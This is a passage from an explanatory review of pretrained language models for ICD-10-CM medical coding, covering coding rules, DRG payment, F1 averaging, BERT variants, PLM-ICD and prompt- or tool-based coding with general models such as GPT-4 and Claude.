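# Pretrained Language Models in Medical Coding: Convenience and the Need for Task-Specific Validation

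## What is medical coding, and what does it mean to use a pretrained model as it comes?

Medical coding means translating a patient's record into standard codes. If a doctor writes that a patient had pneumonia, a coder finds the matching entry in an official list, and that entry goes to the insurer that pays for the care and to the agencies that count diseases. Hospitals in the United States report diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and inpatient procedures in a companion list, ICD-10-PCS. A third list, CPT, covers the procedures and services doctors bill for. The work is slow. Certified coders in Taiwan, where hospitals also use ICD-10-CM, need an average of 22 minutes for one inpatient record, according to *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM...* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026).

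A pretrained language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text before anyone applies it to coding. A hospital can rent or download one and use it to generate codes the same day, without collecting training examples or hiring a research team. Whether those codes are good enough for billing depends on what coding involves, most of which can be seen in a single hospital stay.

### One stay, from discharge summary to payment

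A hypothetical 74-year-old patient has Parkinson's disease, related dementia, and high blood pressure. She is admitted to hospital with pneumonia, develops an acute kidney injury on the ward, recovers, and goes home. Her doctor writes a discharge summary, the note written at the end of a hospital stay. It lists all these conditions, as well as a stomach ulcer that healed years ago.

The coder assigns five codes: J18.9 for pneumonia with no named organism, N17.9 for the kidney injury, a code from category G20 for Parkinson's disease, F02.80 for the dementia and I10 for the high blood pressure. The ulcer gets none. Pneumonia goes first because it is the principal diagnosis, which CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) define as the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible" for the admission. (CMS is the federal agency that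 runs Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans; NCHS is the national statistics office for health.)

Software called a grouper then assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group, or DRG, which sets the payment. CMS's *MS-DRG Classifications and Software* lists the inputs as the principal diagnosis, up to 24 other diagnoses and up to 25 procedures, plus age, sex and discharge status for a small number of groups. HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates* counts 772 Medicare groups in fiscal 2026 and 768 in fiscal 2027. Most of these groups cover the same illness as another group, at a different level of severity. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* splits simple pneumonia into three groups: DRG 193 for patients who also had a major complication or comorbidity, 194 for those who had an ordinary one, and 195 for those who had neither. If the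 kidney injury counts as an ordinary complication and nothing else on the patient's list ranks higher, her stay falls into DRG 194.

The payment is the hospital's rate per case multiplied by the weight of the DRG, which measures how costly such stays are compared with the average stay. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* lists national base rates of $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital. CMS published a correction to the rule in September, so the final figures may differ slightly. At these rates, a DRG with a weight of 1.0 would bring about $7,389, and one with a weight of 1.2 about $8,867, before adjustments for local wages, resident training, low-income patients and unusually expensive cases. The base rate doesn't depend on the patient's condition, so payment varies from one stay to the next mainly because of the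 DRG, which is determined by the codes. Medicare and its beneficiaries spent $109.3 billion through this system in fiscal 2023, according to *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

### What a coder does

In the official method, the coder first looks up the term in the Alphabetic Index, which lists conditions by name with a code for each, and then verifies that code in the Tabular List, which arranges all codes by chapter and notes what each one includes and excludes. The second lookup matters because the Index often gives only the beginning of a code. For example, S72.141D stands for a displaced fracture at the top of the right thigh bone, seen at a later visit and healing routinely. Only the Tabular List supplies the side of the body and the seventh character, and a code that lacks a required seventh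 character is invalid.

Coders must then apply the guidelines, which run to 121 pages in the current edition and are mandatory under federal law. Many of them cover what to leave out. A secondary condition is listed only if it affected the patient's care by needing evaluation, treatment or a diagnostic procedure, lengthening the stay, or requiring more nursing. The high blood pressure is listed because the ward kept treating it, but the healed ulcer is left out even though the doctor wrote it down. Coders also leave out an abnormal laboratory value unless the doctor has indicated that it matters, and they should ask the doctor when the record is unclear or contradictory.

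Some rules depend on facts outside the sentence the coder is reading. If an inpatient discharge summary says "probable pneumonia", the coder records pneumonia as if the doctor had confirmed it. In an outpatient clinic, the coder must not record pneumonia from the same words and records the cough or fever instead. The classification's rules also require coders to assume that certain pairs of conditions are causally linked, and to record the link even when no doctor has stated it.

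### What makes the task hard for a model

One difficulty is the number of codes. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, count about 72,000 billable ICD-10-CM codes and describe the Tabular List as a tree in which only the outermost branches are valid on a bill. N17 (acute kidney failure) is a category that no insurer will accept, while N17.9 and N17.0 (kidney failure with tubular necrosis) are billable codes. A model can therefore identify the illness correctly and still get the end of the code wrong. The list also changes. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* describes two new codes for low body weight in adults, Z68.18 and Z68.19, in the fiscal 2027 edition. A model whose training ended before their release cannot have learned them.

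Most codes are rare. Dai and colleagues gathered two years of discharge summaries from one large Taiwanese hospital, 125,820 in all, and found 11,991 different codes, about a sixth of the American billable list. A model trained on such a hospital's records has no examples of the other five sixths, and only a handful of examples of many codes that do occur. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested PLM-ICD, a 2022 coding model that is still a standard baseline, and found that it scored much lower on rare codes. Its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted codes that are right with the share of right codes that the model finds, was 0.656 on codes with more than 1,000 training examples and 0.227 on codes with 100 or fewer.

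The length of medical records is also an obstacle. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its design and the available hardware limit how many it can read at once. The evidence for a code may be in one line of a long note, or in an operation report that falls beyond the limit.

Some codes must be used together. Under the guidelines, F02.80, the dementia code in the example, cannot be used without a code for the underlying disease before it. A broken hip from a fall at home needs a code for the fracture, another for the fall and often a third for the place, though the doctor's wording may not prompt the third. Yock and colleagues assembled 153 notes with at least one injury or external-cause code. Coders had used codes from both chapters in 117 of these notes, and 123 had a code for the place where the injury happened.

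### Four ways to use a pretrained model

Using a pretrained model "off the shelf" means using at most a prompt, with no training on coded records and no change to the model's architecture. In the simplest case, the hospital sends the model a note with an instruction to list the ICD-10-CM codes, and takes the reply. The same prompt can help one model and harm another, and the hospital can find out which only by testing it on notes that have already been coded. Yuan and colleagues tested two models, both now old, by replacing a one-line prompt with detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step. The F1 score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.398 to 0.556, while that of the smaller Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.416 to 0.272.

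A second way is to leave the model as it is and give it reference works, making it a coding agent that looks codes up over several steps before it answers. The agent that Yock and colleagues built has nine tools. Some search the Index and its special tables for drugs, tumours and external causes, while others open the full Tabular List entry for a code or fetch a section of the guidelines. The tool that submits the answer rejects any code that did not appear in the agent's searches, so the agent cannot submit an invented code. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the tools raised F1 on rare codes from 0.182 to 0.354, but the agent made nearly nine tool calls for every correct code.

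Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself by continuing its training on notes paired with their codes. The datasets vary widely in size. Yuan and colleagues used 67 outpatient notes, each coded independently by two experts. Training Claude 3 Haiku to write each code followed by its description raised its score from 0.406 to 0.569, but training it on the codes alone lowered its score from 0.327 to zero, so fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model worse. Dai and colleagues used 100,656 discharge summaries and models with about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their hardware limited each input to 2,048 tokens. About 85% of the training records fit within that limit, and the team shortened the rest by prioritizing the most important sections.

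The most extensive way to adapt a pretrained model is to rebuild part of it around the task. PLM-ICD is the usual example. It starts with a pretrained encoder, a model that turns text into numerical representations but does not generate text. It adds label-wise attention, a component that weighs the words of the note separately for each code, so that the score for the pneumonia code can depend on the chest X-ray and the score for the kidney code on the blood results. The model then gives each code a probability and outputs every code above a threshold, which Yock and colleagues set at 0.45. Because it has outputs only for the codes on its list during training, it cannot invent a code or produce one added later.

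The demands rise roughly together, but going from the first way to the second mostly requires more software, while going from the second to the third mostly requires more data.

| Way of use | Data | Hardware | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Coded notes for testing | None in-house if a vendor runs the model | Someone to write the prompt, a coder to judge the answers |
| Prompt with lookup tools | The same, plus the current Index, Tabular List and guidelines in searchable form | The same, with many more model calls per note | Software engineers to build the tools and update them with each new edition |
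| Fine-tuning | From dozens of expert-coded notes to 100,000 or more hospital records | Graphics processors for training, or a vendor's training service | Machine-learning engineers, and coders to prepare and check the examples |
| Changed architecture | A large body of coded records, with examples of each code the model is to learn | Graphics processors for training; less to run, since the encoders are small | Engineers who can design, train and retrain a model |

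### Suggesting codes and submitting them

A hospital can use any of these models to suggest codes for a person to decide on, or to send codes to billing without anyone reading them first. Dai and colleagues tested the first use in a 13-week trial, in which ten certified coders worked with the suggestions on screen during their ordinary shifts. Yock and colleagues rule out the second use for their own systems and require expert review of every code. Selective automation falls between the two, with the model coding alone only where it is confident enough and passing the remaining cases to a coder.

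A hospital could reasonably accept a model for suggesting codes to a human coder but refuse the same model, with the same F1, for submitting codes on its own. A coder who notices an unnecessary suggestion can reject it in a few seconds, and a longer list may even help by including conditions that a tired reader would miss. If the model submits its own codes, the unnecessary code goes on the claim.

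### How to read a score

Researchers score a model against gold codes, the codes that human coders assigned to the same record. Most published work takes these from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two collections of de-identified records from one Boston hospital that researchers can obtain under a data use agreement. Both pair discharge summaries with the codes that the hospital's coders assigned to the stay. MIMIC-III contains intensive-care data with codes from ICD-9, the older American list. Yuan and colleagues describe MIMIC-IV the same way, but it also holds ICD-10-CM codes, which Yock and colleagues used. Yock and colleagues also object that the gold codes cover the whole stay across all departments, while the model receives only part of the paperwork. Some gold codes therefore have no visible support in the text, and others are plainly wrong, which affects any score from these records.

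Suppose a model predicts J18.9, F02.80, I10, N17.0 and K25.9 for the pneumonia patient, whose five gold codes were listed earlier. The first three are right. N17.0 is close but is for the wrong kind of kidney failure. K25.9 is wrong because it is for a current stomach ulcer, and the patient's has healed. The model has also missed N17.9 and the Parkinson's code.

Precision is the share of predicted codes that are right, here 3 of 5, or 0.6. Recall is the share of gold codes that the model found, also 3 of 5. F1 is their harmonic mean:

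F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't score well by listing every code. If a model made 25 predictions that included all five gold codes, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.2. The ordinary average of the two is 0.6, but F1 is 0.33.

F1 leaves out several distinctions that matter to a coder. The near miss on the kidneys lowers the score as much as the ulcer error does. F02.80 gets full credit, although the guidelines forbid that entry without the Parkinson's code before it. F1 also ignores the order of the codes, so a model could name all five, put the wrong one first, and score 1.0 while still sending the stay to a different DRG.

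With more than one note, the F1 score depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a second patient has only pneumonia, and the model correctly predicts J18.9 alone. Micro averaging pools the predictions from both notes. Of the 6 predictions, 4 are right, and the model found 4 of the 6 gold codes, so F1 is 0.67. Per-note averaging computes F1 for each patient and takes the mean of 0.6 and 1.0, which is 0.80. Macro averaging computes F1 for each code and takes the mean over codes. Seven codes appear among the gold codes and the predictions, three with an F1 of 1 and four with 0, so the mean is 0.43. Counting only the five codes in the gold set gives 0.60.

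The same answers from the same model can score differently depending on how they are averaged. Micro averages mostly reflect common codes, because those supply most of the predictions. A macro average weights every code equally, whether it occurs twice or ten thousand times, and is usually much lower than the micro average. Per-note averages favour a model that does well on short, simple records.

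Published scores for PLM-ICD vary widely. Yuan and colleagues report 0.248, averaged per note, on outpatient records. Yock and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 0.656 on common codes in Boston discharge summaries. Dai and colleagues, who trained PLM-ICD on their own hospital's records, report 0.678 across all codes and 0.842 on the 50 most frequent. The first three scores differ in records, training and averaging, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from each. Shortening the list of codes was enough to raise the score from 0.678 to 0.842 on the same hospital's test records.

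## Did the first pretrained models code well without changes to their architecture?

The first pretrained models that researchers tried on medical coding were versions of BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. BERT had raised scores on most language tasks, and researchers usually adapted it by adding one output layer and fine-tuning it on labelled examples. In *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?*, Ji, Hölttä and Marttinen (2021) asked whether coding would need more engineering than that. They called pretrained models "a convenient plug-and-play solution" but concluded that conventional networks trained from scratch coded better.

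A "plug-and-play" model needed more preparation in 2021 than it does now. BERT cannot follow a prompt, so every model in the study had to be trained on thousands of coded discharge summaries before it could assign codes. Using one would have saved a hospital design work, but would not have reduced the labelled data it needed.

### Seven models and two lists of codes

The seven BERT models share nearly the same structure and differ mainly in the text they learned from. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned them on MIMIC-III in two settings. One used the 50 most frequent codes, with 8,066 summaries for training and 1,729 for testing. The other used all 8,921 ICD-9 diagnosis and procedure codes in the collection, with 47,723 summaries for training and 3,372 for testing. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, report an average of 5.7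 codes per note in the 50-code setting and 15.9 in the full one.

The table gives micro-F1 for three versions of each model. These papers multiply F1 by 100, so 68.1 stands for 0.681.

| Model | Text it learned from | First 512 tokens, 50 codes | Hierarchical, 50 codes | Hierarchical with label-wise attention, 50 codes | Same, 8,921 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Books and Wikipedia | 51.6 | 59.4 | 54.2 | 44.1 |
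| BlueBERT | Biomedical text and MIMIC-III notes | 36.6 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 42.5 |
| BioBERT | BERT's text, then biomedical articles | 55.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 47.0 |
| BioRedditBERT | BioBERT's text, then health posts on Reddit | 55.5 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 40.6 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical articles only | 57.3 | 64.2 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| SapBERT | Biomedical text and a medical thesaurus | 56.8 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 46.8 |
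| ClinicalBERT | General and biomedical text, then hospital notes | 56.9 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 46.6 |

### From the first 512 tokens to most of the note

BERT compares every token in its input with every other, so computation grows with the square of the input's length, and its designers set the maximum at 512 tokens. The average MIMIC-III note has about 2,000 tokens, according to *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022). The simplest workaround is to keep the first 512 tokens and discard the rest. BERT then condenses those tokens into one vector (a list of numbers), from which the output layer computes a probability for every code.

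This version is the closest to using BERT with its architecture unchanged, and PubMedBERT scored 57.3 with it. Cutting the text at 512 tokens can remove the evidence for a code. The pneumonia patient in the earlier example developed her kidney injury on the ward, and a discharge summary usually describes events on the ward after the history and admission findings. If the description of her injury comes after token 512, pretraining can't help the model find the kidney code.

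The hierarchical version takes in up to 2,500 tokens. It splits the note into segments, BERT encodes each one separately, and a second, much smaller network combines the results. Processing all 2,500 tokens in one pass would take about 24 times as many comparisons between tokens as a 512-token pass, while five separate segments take only about five times as many. The drawback is that a word in one segment can affect how a word in another is interpreted only through the second network. All seven models improved, by between 5.6 and 28.5 points. PubMedBERT rose from 57.3 to 64.2, and BlueBERT gained the most, in large part because it started unusually low.

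### A separate reading of the note for each code

Both versions still condense the whole note into one vector, which is then used to predict every code. Mullenbach and colleagues had introduced label-wise attention in 2018 to avoid this, in a model called CAML, reasoning that different codes depend on different short snippets of the note.

Suppose h_n is the vector for the nth token, and u_c is a vector that the model learns for code c. The weight of token n for code c is

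α(c,n) = exp(h_n · u_c) / Σ_m exp(h_m · u_c)

The dot product h_n · u_c is the token's score for that code. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum (an operation called softmax) turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 over the note. The model then uses the weights to build a separate summary of the note for each code, and computes a probability from it:

v_c = Σ_n α(c,n) h_n

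p_c = σ(β_c · v_c + b_c)

Here the model also learns the numbers β_c and b_c for code c, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues write the first two steps for all tokens and codes at once as A = Softmax(HU) and V = AᵀH, where H holds the token vectors and U the code vectors.

For example, a note might consist of three words, "consolidation", "creatinine" and "home". If their scores for the pneumonia code are 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the summary for that code consists mostly of "consolidation". If their scores for the kidney code are 0, 2 and 0, its summary consists mostly of "creatinine".

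The drawback is that every code needs its own vectors, and the model has very little data to learn them from when a code occurs in only three training notes. Mullenbach and colleagues tried to help rare codes by pulling their vectors towards those of codes with similar descriptions, but micro-F1 on the full list of codes fell from 53.9 to 52.9.

Label-wise attention raised PubMedBERT's score from 64.2 to 68.1 on the short list, but it helped less consistently than the longer input did. ClinicalBERT gained 2.3 points and three other models gained about half a point each, while SapBERT lost 0.6 and BERT-base lost 5.2.

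The number of codes probably explains part of this, since one summary vector apparently works well enough for 50 codes but not for 9,000. CAML is a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older type of model that slides small filters over the text to detect short runs of words. On the full list it scored 53.9, against 41.9 for a plain CNN without label-wise attention, even though the plain CNN had more parameters. On 50 codes the plain CNN was slightly ahead, at 62.5 against 61.4. *A Pseudo Label-wise Attention Network for Automatic ICD Coding* (2021) found a similar divide among other models on the full list, where those without label-wise attention scored below 50 and those with it generally scored above 50.

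### Did the older networks really win?

Ji and colleagues based their conclusion partly on a plain CNN that they had retrained. They report that it beat more advanced models on the 50 frequent codes, but this is much less clear from their tables.

The CNN scored higher on AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right code above a randomly chosen wrong one. Its micro-AUC was 93.1, against 90.8 for PubMedBERT with both changes. PubMedBERT scored higher on F1, at 68.1 against 67.1, and also on macro-F1. AUC measures only the ranking, whereas F1 evaluates the codes the model would output, so F1 is closer to what a hospital would see.

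A one-point lead is weak evidence in either direction. For BERT-base with the same two changes on the same 50 codes, one table reports a score of 54.2 and another reports 50.8. The CNN's results varied at least as much. Ji and colleagues used the same number of filters, filter width, dropout and learning rate that Mullenbach and colleagues had chosen for their plain CNN in 2018, but their score was 4.6 points higher than the published one on the short list and 5.4 points lower on the full list.

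On the full list, the retrained plain CNN scored 36.5, below all seven BERT models, the best of which scored 47.0. But CAML scored 53.9, and MultiResCNN, a 2020 network that also has label-wise attention, had scored 55.2. The claim that conventional networks coded better therefore holds for the full list, which is the one closer to real coding. The networks that support it were designed for the task, though.

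BERT's seven-point deficit to CAML was puzzling because BERT also had label-wise attention. In *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding*, Pascual, Luck and Wattenhofer (2021), who worked with PubMedBERT, attributed the limits of BERT-based models to the difficulty of fine-tuning them on long text and called for better ways to combine information from different parts of a note. *BERT for Long Documents* (2022) reported that a standard transformer, the type of network BERT is, could beat a prominent CNN-based method once it had a suitable way of processing long notes.

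### How PLM-ICD met the three obstacles

To measure what limited BERT's performance, Huang and colleagues first tested the effect of text length on LAAT, a strong 2020 coding model that combines label-wise attention with a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word. LAAT's micro-F1 on the full list fell from 57.5 to 47.3 when its input was cut from 4,000 words to 512, which left out most of the note.

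To test the effect of the number of codes, they compared LAAT with a BERT that processed the long note but had no label-wise attention. BERT was 6.1 points behind on 50 codes and 16.6 points behind on the full list, where it scored 40.9. The third obstacle was vocabulary, since ordinary BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which contain little clinical writing.

PLM-ICD has one component for each obstacle. To handle medical vocabulary, it replaces general BERT with RoBERTa-PM, a related encoder pretrained on biomedical and clinical text. To handle long documents, it splits up to 3,072 tokens into segments of 128, encodes each segment separately, and joins the token vectors into one sequence. To handle the number of codes, it applies label-wise attention to the whole sequence, using LAAT's version, which passes the token vectors through one extra layer before computing the attention weights.

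Performance depended heavily on how a model combined the segments. An earlier model, Zhang, Liu and Razavian's *BERT-XML* (2020), made separate predictions for each segment and kept the highest probability for each code. This method has trouble when the evidence is scattered. If one segment mentions a broken hip and another says that it is healing routinely, neither contains enough for the full code. When Huang and colleagues used this method in PLM-ICD, micro-F1 fell from 59.8 to 54.6. A hierarchical BERT scored 42.7. Its design came from earlier work on legal texts and may differ in detail from the one that Ji and colleagues built, but the result suggests that the upper network was one reason their models did so poorly on the full list.

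Removing label-wise attention lowered the score to 48.0, a larger drop than changing the segments caused. The complete model scored 59.8, the best micro-F1 published for the full MIMIC-III list at the time. The next best was 58.9, from a convolutional model called EffectiveCAN, and LAAT had reached 57.5. On macro-F1, PLM-ICD scored 10.4, below the 12.7 of a model that also used the codes' written descriptions.

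Huang and colleagues trained everything on a single consumer graphics card. Their results were sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Lowering the rate reduced micro-F1 by about three points, and keeping it constant throughout training reduced it by about four.

### What a fair rerun changed

By 2023, researchers had published many models, each scoring slightly higher than the last. Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, retrained the leading models under identical conditions. They drew new training and test sets with codes spread more evenly between them, and tuned each model's settings and output threshold. Several models had scored too low in earlier comparisons because of poorly chosen settings and poorly drawn test sets.

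PLM-ICD still scored highest on the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV, but its lead was smaller than before. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) reprints micro-F1 scores of 58.5 for PLM-ICD, 57.9 for LAAT and 55.4 for CAML. PLM-ICD's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 between training runs, more than its lead over LAAT. It led CAML by 3.1 points, compared with 5.9 in the original MIMIC-III results, although the two comparisons use different records. A good part of the apparent progress since 2018 may have come from better training of the newer models.

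Others have found PLM-ICD hard to reproduce. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) used the training code from the 2023 replication and got notably lower scores for PLM-ICD than those already published. Its results section omits PLM-ICD and covers three older models. A hospital that trains the model itself will probably need to spend time adjusting settings and may not get the published score.

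Edin and colleagues also found that earlier papers had calculated macro-F1 badly, and that correcting the calculation doubled it. Every model still struggled with rare codes, which micro-F1 can hide almost completely. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system that coded the 500 most common codes perfectly and ignored all the others would have a micro-F1 of 84.2 and a macro-F1 of 5.2. Macro-F1 also depends on which codes are included. On the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV, PLM-ICD has a macro-F1 of 21.1 in the replication, which leaves out codes that occur fewer than ten times, and 4.9 in *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), a separate benchmark that uses the full list.

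Length, on the other hand, had only a negligible effect on the errors in the replication. This is consistent with the ten points that LAAT lost when Huang and colleagues shortened its input, because cutting a 2,000-token note at 512 tokens removes most of the evidence. Once a model can take in nearly the whole note, raising the limit further helps little. PLM-ICD gained only 0.4 points on validation data when Huang and colleagues doubled its limit from 3,072 tokens to 6,144.

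### How much the pretraining was worth

Huang and colleagues tested PLM-ICD with an encoder pretrained only on general text, keeping the segments and the label-wise attention. Micro-F1 dropped from 59.8 to 54.2, about what CAML had achieved in 2018 without a pretrained language model. With an architecture that suited the task, medical pretraining therefore added 5.6 points.

Some of that gain came from the way the encoder splits words. A general vocabulary breaks medical terms into many pieces, which uses up the token limit and splits up the terms' meaning. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which inherited BERT's vocabulary, need 1.60 tokens per word on these notes, while RoBERTa-PM needs 1.35. PLM-ICD's limit of 3,072 tokens therefore fits about 1,900 words of a note with BERT's vocabulary and about 2,300 with RoBERTa-PM's. Within PLM-ICD, the two encoders with a biomedical vocabulary scored 59.5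 and 59.8, and the two with BERT's vocabulary scored 57.8 and 57.9. RoBERTa-PM had already been trained on MIMIC-III notes (without their codes) before fine-tuning, so it had a further advantage on this hospital's style of writing that it would not have at most other hospitals.

More recent work suggests that a hospital with enough coded records could do nearly as well without a pretrained language model. Liu and Nguyen trained a recurrent network with label-wise attention on MIMIC's ICD-9 and ICD-10 records together, building each code's vector from its written description. On the same ICD-10 test as the replication, the network reached a micro-F1 of 58.0 against PLM-ICD's 58.5, and a macro-F1 of 29.9 against 21.1. It has 37 million parameters, compared with PLM-ICD's 137 million. Most of the improvement on less frequent codes came without the extra ICD-9 records, which added only two points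 to the macro-F1.

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) reports that PLM-ICD is still difficult to beat on the full list, even for much larger language models further trained on coding. But its medical encoder was not enough on its own, because without label-wise attention the model scored 48.0, one point above the best BERT model of 2021 and almost six below CAML. Pretraining began to help on the full list only after researchers adapted the architecture to long notes and thousands of codes.

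## How well do general language models code without training on the task?

PLM-ICD and earlier neural networks had to be trained on thousands of notes before they could code a new one. With generative models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, a user can skip that training and simply paste in a note and ask for the codes. The answers have improved since then, but in studies from 2026, a general model working from a prompt alone still reaches an F1 of only about 0.4 on Boston discharge summaries. When it can search the official code books, such a model can outperform PLM-ICD on rare codes, but it remains behind on common ones, which make up most of a hospital's coding.

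### The first attempts, in 2023

In *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models* (2023), Boyle, Kascenas and colleagues presented what they believed was the first coding method that needed no training on the task. MIMIC's terms of use prohibited sending its records to OpenAI, so they used CodiEsp, a public collection of expert-coded Spanish case notes, and had GPT-3.5 translate them into English. The test set has 250 notes and 1,767 different codes.

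The plain prompt told the model that it was a clinical coder and asked for the appropriate codes. GPT-4 returned plausible lists that contained errors. In one, it labelled C63.2 as cancer of the left testis, but that code is for cancer of the scrotum.

Another method had the model search the classification from the top, so that it relied less on memory. A program gave the model the note and the chapter titles, and prompted it to pick the chapters the note mentioned. It repeated this with the subdivisions of each chosen chapter, and so on down to the billable codes.

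| Method | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, trained on Boston records | 0.225 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.161 | 0.242 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| GPT-4, tree search | 0.087 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.225 |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | 0.159 | 0.206 | 0.179 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2, plain prompt | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

With GPT-4, the tree search found a third of the right codes, more than any other method, but it also produced more than ten wrong codes for each right one. It often failed to choose between neighbouring codes, and for one patient it returned mononucleosis both with and without complications. The search also couldn't recover from mistakes near the top of the tree. GPT-4 reached the right chapter for 83.5% of the codes but the right block within the chapter for only 50.1%, so half of the codes were out of reach after two decisions.

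GPT-4 came close to PLM-ICD on the translated Spanish notes largely because PLM-ICD did badly on them. PLM-ICD's micro-F1 was 0.219, compared with 0.585 on Boston records like those it was trained on. The comparison between the two models is fair for a hospital that has no coded records of its own and would have to use a model trained elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about a hospital that could train one.

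### Knowing a code and coding a note

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the narrower task of giving the code that matches a standard description. The test covered every code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 33.9% of the 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of the 3,673 CPT codes exactly right. On ICD-10-CM, GPT-3.5 got 18.2%, Google's Gemini Pro 4.8% and Meta's Llama 2 1.5%.

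A language model working from memory has no table in which to look up a code, though the task seems suited to one. It generates a code as it does any other text, one token at a time, based on what followed similar text in its training data. The tokens may not match the structure of the code. In S72.141D, for instance, one token might combine the side of the body with part of the fracture type, which obscures the fact that the two vary independently. A rare code may also have appeared next to its description only a few times in the training data, while many neighbouring codes begin with the same characters.

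The errors fit this explanation. GPT-4 usually got the first three characters right but made mistakes in the rest, and all the models did better on short codes and on codes the hospitals used often. For some descriptions, no rewording of the prompt produced the right code.

The 33.9% figure weights every code equally, and half of those codes had occurred nine times or fewer in the year. Soroush and colleagues also drew a sample of 200 codes weighted by how often the hospitals used them, with a median of 1,735 uses. GPT-4 got 75.5% of these right. By the end of 2023, it could give the correct code for most everyday illnesses, and its low overall score came mainly from less common codes.

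Of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes, 18.5% did not exist and 12.7% were real but too general to bill. The other 68.8% were billable codes for something else, so checking whether a code exists would not catch them.

Coding a note involves much more than this test. Before it needs the code itself, the model has to find the conditions in the text, leave out those that did not affect the stay, and decide how specific the record allows it to be. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate these steps. The Amazon team joined the official descriptions of one to five random codes into a short text and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the codes. They ran the same methods on 8,066 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The table gives micro-F1 as of October 2026, with LAAT, the recurrent network from 2020, for comparison.

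| Method | Descriptions of any ICD-10-CM codes | Descriptions of codes in the Boston training data | Boston discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, prompt only | 0.438 | 0.811 | 0.419 |
| Opus 4.6, with a search of code descriptions | 0.698 | 0.931 | 0.369 |
| LAAT, trained on Boston records | 0.008 | 0.117 | 0.581 |

A test of recall is a poor guide to how well a system will code notes. LAAT failed almost completely on bare descriptions but coded real notes best. Searching the descriptions greatly helped Opus 4.6 when the text already contained the official wording, but lowered its score when the text was a doctor's summary.

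Cohen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 the official descriptions of the right codes for the Boston summaries, and its F1 rose from 0.419 to 0.871. The remaining gap of about 0.13 to a perfect score comes from errors in writing the codes. The other 0.45 comes from failures to identify what to code, including conditions that the hospital's coders found elsewhere in the chart.

The same model did worse on conversations, with an F1 of 0.314 on transcripts of 3,000 American primary-care visits from 2025. Much of what a coder needs is never said aloud. The team attributed about a third of the facts missing from notes drafted from these transcripts to information that was only in the patient's chart, and another third to examination findings that nobody had spoken. Letting the model ask up to five questions raised F1 to 0.443, but a second copy of the model answered them while seeing the correct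 codes, so a busy doctor would probably help less.

### Coding with the reference books open

If memory is unreliable, the model can look codes up as a human coder does. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, built a system on this principle, which later work calls CodeSeeker. It follows four fixed steps taken from the training of coders in Britain's National Health Service:

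1. The model copies out the passages of the note that might justify a code.
2. For each passage, a search retrieves the ten closest terms in the Alphabetic Index, and the model picks those that fit.
3. The model checks the resulting candidates against the guidelines for their chapter and drops the ones that do not apply.
4. It reads the instructions attached to the surviving codes in the Tabular List, resolves conflicts between them and puts them in order.

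The team tested the four-step method on MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III charts in which people had marked the evidence for each code. With about 1,000 codes to choose from, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama had a micro-F1 of 0.28 when it was only given the list in its prompt and 0.38 when it followed the four steps. The largest model tested had a lower micro-F1 than PLM-ICD (0.43 against 0.48) but a higher macro-F1 (0.28 against 0.25). When the 70-billion-parameter model had to search all 70,000 codes, its micro-F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and its macro-F1 from 0.24 to 0.14. Hospital coders have to use the full list, so scores on a shortened one overstate how well a model would do in a hospital.

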